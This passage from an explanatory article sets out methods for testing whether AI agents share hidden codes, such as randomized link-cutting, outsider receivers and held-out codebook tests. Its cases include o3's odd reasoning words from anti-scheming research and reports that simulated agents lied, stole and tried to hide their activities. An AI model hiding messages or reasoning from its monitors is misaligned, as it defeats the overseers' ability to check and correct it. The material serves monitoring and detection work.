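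The next step is to try to reproduce the pattern in fresh runs with the same model versions, prompts and settings. The number of runs needed depends on how often the agents might use the code. If they use it in one run out of ten, ten fresh runs have a 35% chance of containing no example. It takes 44 runs to bring that chance below 1%.

If the pattern returns, the investigator can cut the link between the agents in some runs and leave it open in others. Cutting the link is the equivalent of pointing the telescope away. The order should be random, because blc1 showed that a regular schedule can match something unrelated. If six of twelve runs are chosen at random to have an open link, an unrelated effect that occurs in six runs has only a 1 in 924 chance of occurring in exactly those six.

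The investigator can then give the message to other receivers that are in the same situation and have the same open information:

| Original partner reacts | Same model without the shared history reacts | Different model reacts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The meaning is open, or the text affects most models |
| Yes | Yes | No | Copies of the model share a habit |
| Yes | No | No | The partners share a convention or a private instruction |
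| No | No | No | The text has no visible effect on this task |

A different model may fail to react only because it is less capable. The same problem affects the choice of outsider for the steganographic gap.

### Looking for innocent causes

Some causes are easy to check. The word "harbour" may come from a document or system prompt that both agents received. Searching every file, web page and tool result they read can reveal copied text. If the word turns up just as often when the model works alone, it is probably a habit from training.

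Tokenisation is harder to spot. A string that looks meaningless to a person may contain tokens that are pieces of real words, and the logged token IDs will show this.

Even a string that looks perfectly random can have an ordinary purpose. According to Baronchelli's *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), some agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident began signing their messages cryptographically after they came across impersonators. A digital signature looks random, but anyone with the signer's public key can check whether it is valid. A valid signature would explain most of the string, although some signature schemes let the signer choose part of it.

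The investigator should also search old logs for similar cases, including those the detector rejected. If "harbour" appears in hundreds of runs and B bid low only in the few that raised an alarm, the detector may have picked out a coincidence.

### Testing a claimed code on new messages

A claimed code has to work on messages that weren't used to find it. If 30 messages each contain a different odd phrase, an investigator can give every phrase a meaning that matches what the receiver did next. The resulting codebook will fit all 30 messages even if the phrases carry no hidden meaning.

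To test a codebook, the investigator fixes it and then uses it to predict what receivers will do after new messages. If there are four equally likely actions, guessing will be right about 10 times in 40, and will be right 18 or more times in only about one of every 200 sets of 40. The investigator can usually do better than guessing by reading the open text and knowing the task. The codebook should have to produce better predictions than the investigator can make without it, since otherwise it adds nothing.

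An even stronger test is to write new messages with the codebook and see whether they have the predicted effect. This should happen in a simulation, where a message that works can do no harm.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, in which two bots negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from human negotiations and then practised against each other. When both kept learning during practice, their messages drifted away from English. One bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept repeating "to me".

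Researchers at Facebook wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed their experiment to let only one bot learn while its partner stayed fixed. News stories wrongly reported that Facebook had shut the bots down for inventing their own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected publicly that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI.

The cause is fairly clear. Training rewarded the bots for good deals and not for good English, so nothing kept them using normal English as both bots changed. It is less clear whether the repetition meant anything. Batra suggested that bots might repeat a word to show how many items they want. Anyone with the full logs could test this by checking whether the number of repetitions predicted the bot's later demands, but the famous transcript is much too short to settle the question.

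### DALL-E 2's made-up words

DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, often drew gibberish when a picture was supposed to contain writing. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), Daras and Dimakis typed some of this gibberish back in as a prompt. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds, and another phrase often produced insects. They suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary.

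Feeding the words back in was a good test because it checked whether they had an effect. Other people then tried the phrases in different prompts. Benjamin Hilton, a researcher, reported on Twitter that the insect phrase also produced many things besides insects, and that it often stopped producing insects when he asked for a different style of picture. The bird phrase was more consistent.

Tokenisation offers a simple explanation for the birds. "Apoploe" begins like Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family, and the whole phrase looks like the Latin name of a species. Raphaël Millière later showed that made-up words assembled from pieces of real ones can produce the matching images, so a string can have a predictable effect without belonging to a secret vocabulary. The bird phrase's effect was repeatable, but the evidence for such a vocabulary was weak, and DALL-E 2 had no second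 system to communicate with.

### The odd words in o3's reasoning

The passage from OpenAI's o3 that Anwar and colleagues cite is part of a wider pattern. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported that the model's private reasoning used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers" in strange ways. Sometimes the meaning was easy to guess, as with "watchers", which seemed to refer to whoever was checking the model's work, but other passages were close to unreadable.

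There are at least three explanations. The words may have acquired private meanings during training. They may be useless leftovers, which training reinforced because they happened to appear in successful answers. Or they may give the model extra steps in which to compute, so that almost any words would do. Someone who can edit the reasoning could tell these apart:

| Explanation | Effect of deleting the words | Effect of replacing them with the same amount of filler |
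|---|---|---|
| Private meaning | Worse answers | Worse answers |
| Useless leftovers | Little change | Little change |
| Extra time to compute | Worse answers | Little change |

Unfamiliar text can itself make a model's answers worse, so the investigator should make similar edits to ordinary words and compare the results. Outsiders couldn't run this test on o3 because OpenAI didn't let them see or edit its full reasoning. The passages alone show only that o3's wording was unusual, and different words may well have different explanations.

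### Slang among Emergence's agents

In September 2026, the New York AI company Emergence published the second season of Emergence World, a simulation in which groups of ten agents lived together for 16 days. Each simulated world ran on a different company's models. The agents developed expressions that spread through their groups. Baronchelli recounts that some began to call independent reviewers "cold hands" and soon used the term without explanation.

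*Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, reports the share of messages that human observers could not understand. It reached about 55% in the Gemini world, about 50% for GPT and over 40% for Claude, but was about 20% for DeepSeek and below 5% for Qwen and Mistral.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline. An outsider reading a hospital's internal messages would not understand many of them either. A fairer test would compare a reader who has seen the whole history with one who sees each message alone. Emergence also ran each world only once, as Baronchelli notes, so the differences between models could be due to chance in how each group developed.

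The most repeated phrase, "the ledger remembers", appeared more than 5,000 times, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). It was a fairly clear warning that past behaviour would count against an agent. Although Mistral's agents used the phrase especially often, their world was among the easiest to understand. Repetition shows that a group has adopted a phrase, not that the group is hiding something in it.

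One DeepSeek agent wrote that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". The researchers could explain "demurrage", which the agents used to mean a tax on idle wealth, but not the rest of the sentence. Their explanation is a reasonable guess from context. To confirm it, someone would have to use it to predict how agents respond to new messages.

Accounts also differ on concealment. *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a report from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, includes a summary of a Bloomberg story. The summary mentions both a language that people struggled to understand and attempts by the agents to hide their activities. Both could be true even if the agents didn't use the language to hide those activities. Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups form conventions, says nobody has shown that the agents deliberately hid their conversations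 or invented an entirely new language.

His earlier work shows that simple simulated agents, groups of people and groups of language models all settle on shared words when they interact repeatedly, even if nobody is in charge. Innocent agents will probably develop slang too, so slang is very weak evidence that a group is colluding.

*GlossoGen* (2026) provides stronger evidence of a new language. Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby led the project, according to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026). Agents handled a simulated emergency in which each knew different things and a budget limited how much they could communicate. When they could review their performance afterwards, capable models developed languages that were not English and had productive rules, which can generate new expressions. New agents could learn these languages, including some models too weak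 to invent one.

Rules of this kind make predictions about unseen messages, so a monitor can test them on new data. The budget also gives the agents an innocent reason to shorten their messages. The most useful result for a monitor is that newcomers can learn the language, because the monitor could teach it to its own agent and use that agent as an interpreter.

### Choosing the right words for a finding

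SETI researchers have tried to put the credibility of a claim into numbers. The Rio Scale 2.0 starts with three scores: how easily others can study the signal (A), how sure the researchers are that their equipment didn't cause it (B), and how likely it is to be artificial and alien (C). It combines them as

J = A + B + C − 20 and δ = 10^((J − 10)/2),

and multiplies δ, the estimated chance that the signal is real, by a score Q for how important it would be. Sheikh and colleagues gave blc1 scores of 6, 8 and 1. The sum comes to −5, which they report as a J of 0, so δ is 0.00001. With a Q of 7, the final score is 0.00007, or effectively zero.

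Sheikh and colleagues complain that the scale is not very informative for signals like blc1. With the same Q, even a J of 8 would give a final score of only 0.7, although δ would be 10%. Because the scale multiplies Q by δ, a trivial claim that is probably true can also get a similar score to a momentous one that is probably false. A report on an AI alarm should therefore give Q and δ separately.

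NASA scientists took a different approach in 2021 with the Confidence of Life Detection scale, which covers any evidence of life beyond Earth. It has seven steps, from a possible signal, through ruling out contamination and non-biological causes, to independent confirmation. Each step corresponds to work that someone has done, which makes it a better model for AI output:

| Wording | What the investigator has shown | What could still explain it |
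|---|---|---|
| Unusual | The output differs from a suitable baseline | A bug, a quirk or a different prompt |
| Repeatable | The same feature returns in fresh runs | A stable habit from training |
| Shared convention | Several agents use it in the same sense | Ordinary jargon |
| Carries information | In new runs, changing it changes what the receiver does | Open communication in an unfamiliar style |
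| Hidden message | The receiver uses information that capable outsiders with the same context can't find | A code that arose by accident |
| Decoded | A fixed codebook predicts new messages and can be used to write ones that work | Further meanings that the codebook misses |

A finding doesn't have to pass through every row in order. For example, an investigator can decode jargon that nobody meant to hide. Calling a code deliberate takes separate evidence of intent, such as reasoning in which the agents plan to keep the monitor from understanding them.

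By this standard, the words in o3's reasoning are unusual, DALL-E 2's bird phrase was repeatable, and "cold hands" is a shared convention. Euronews claimed much more in its 2026 headline, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says*. Sheikh and colleagues were more careful. They thought "candidate" was too strong for blc1 and preferred "signal of interest", but the name had already stuck.
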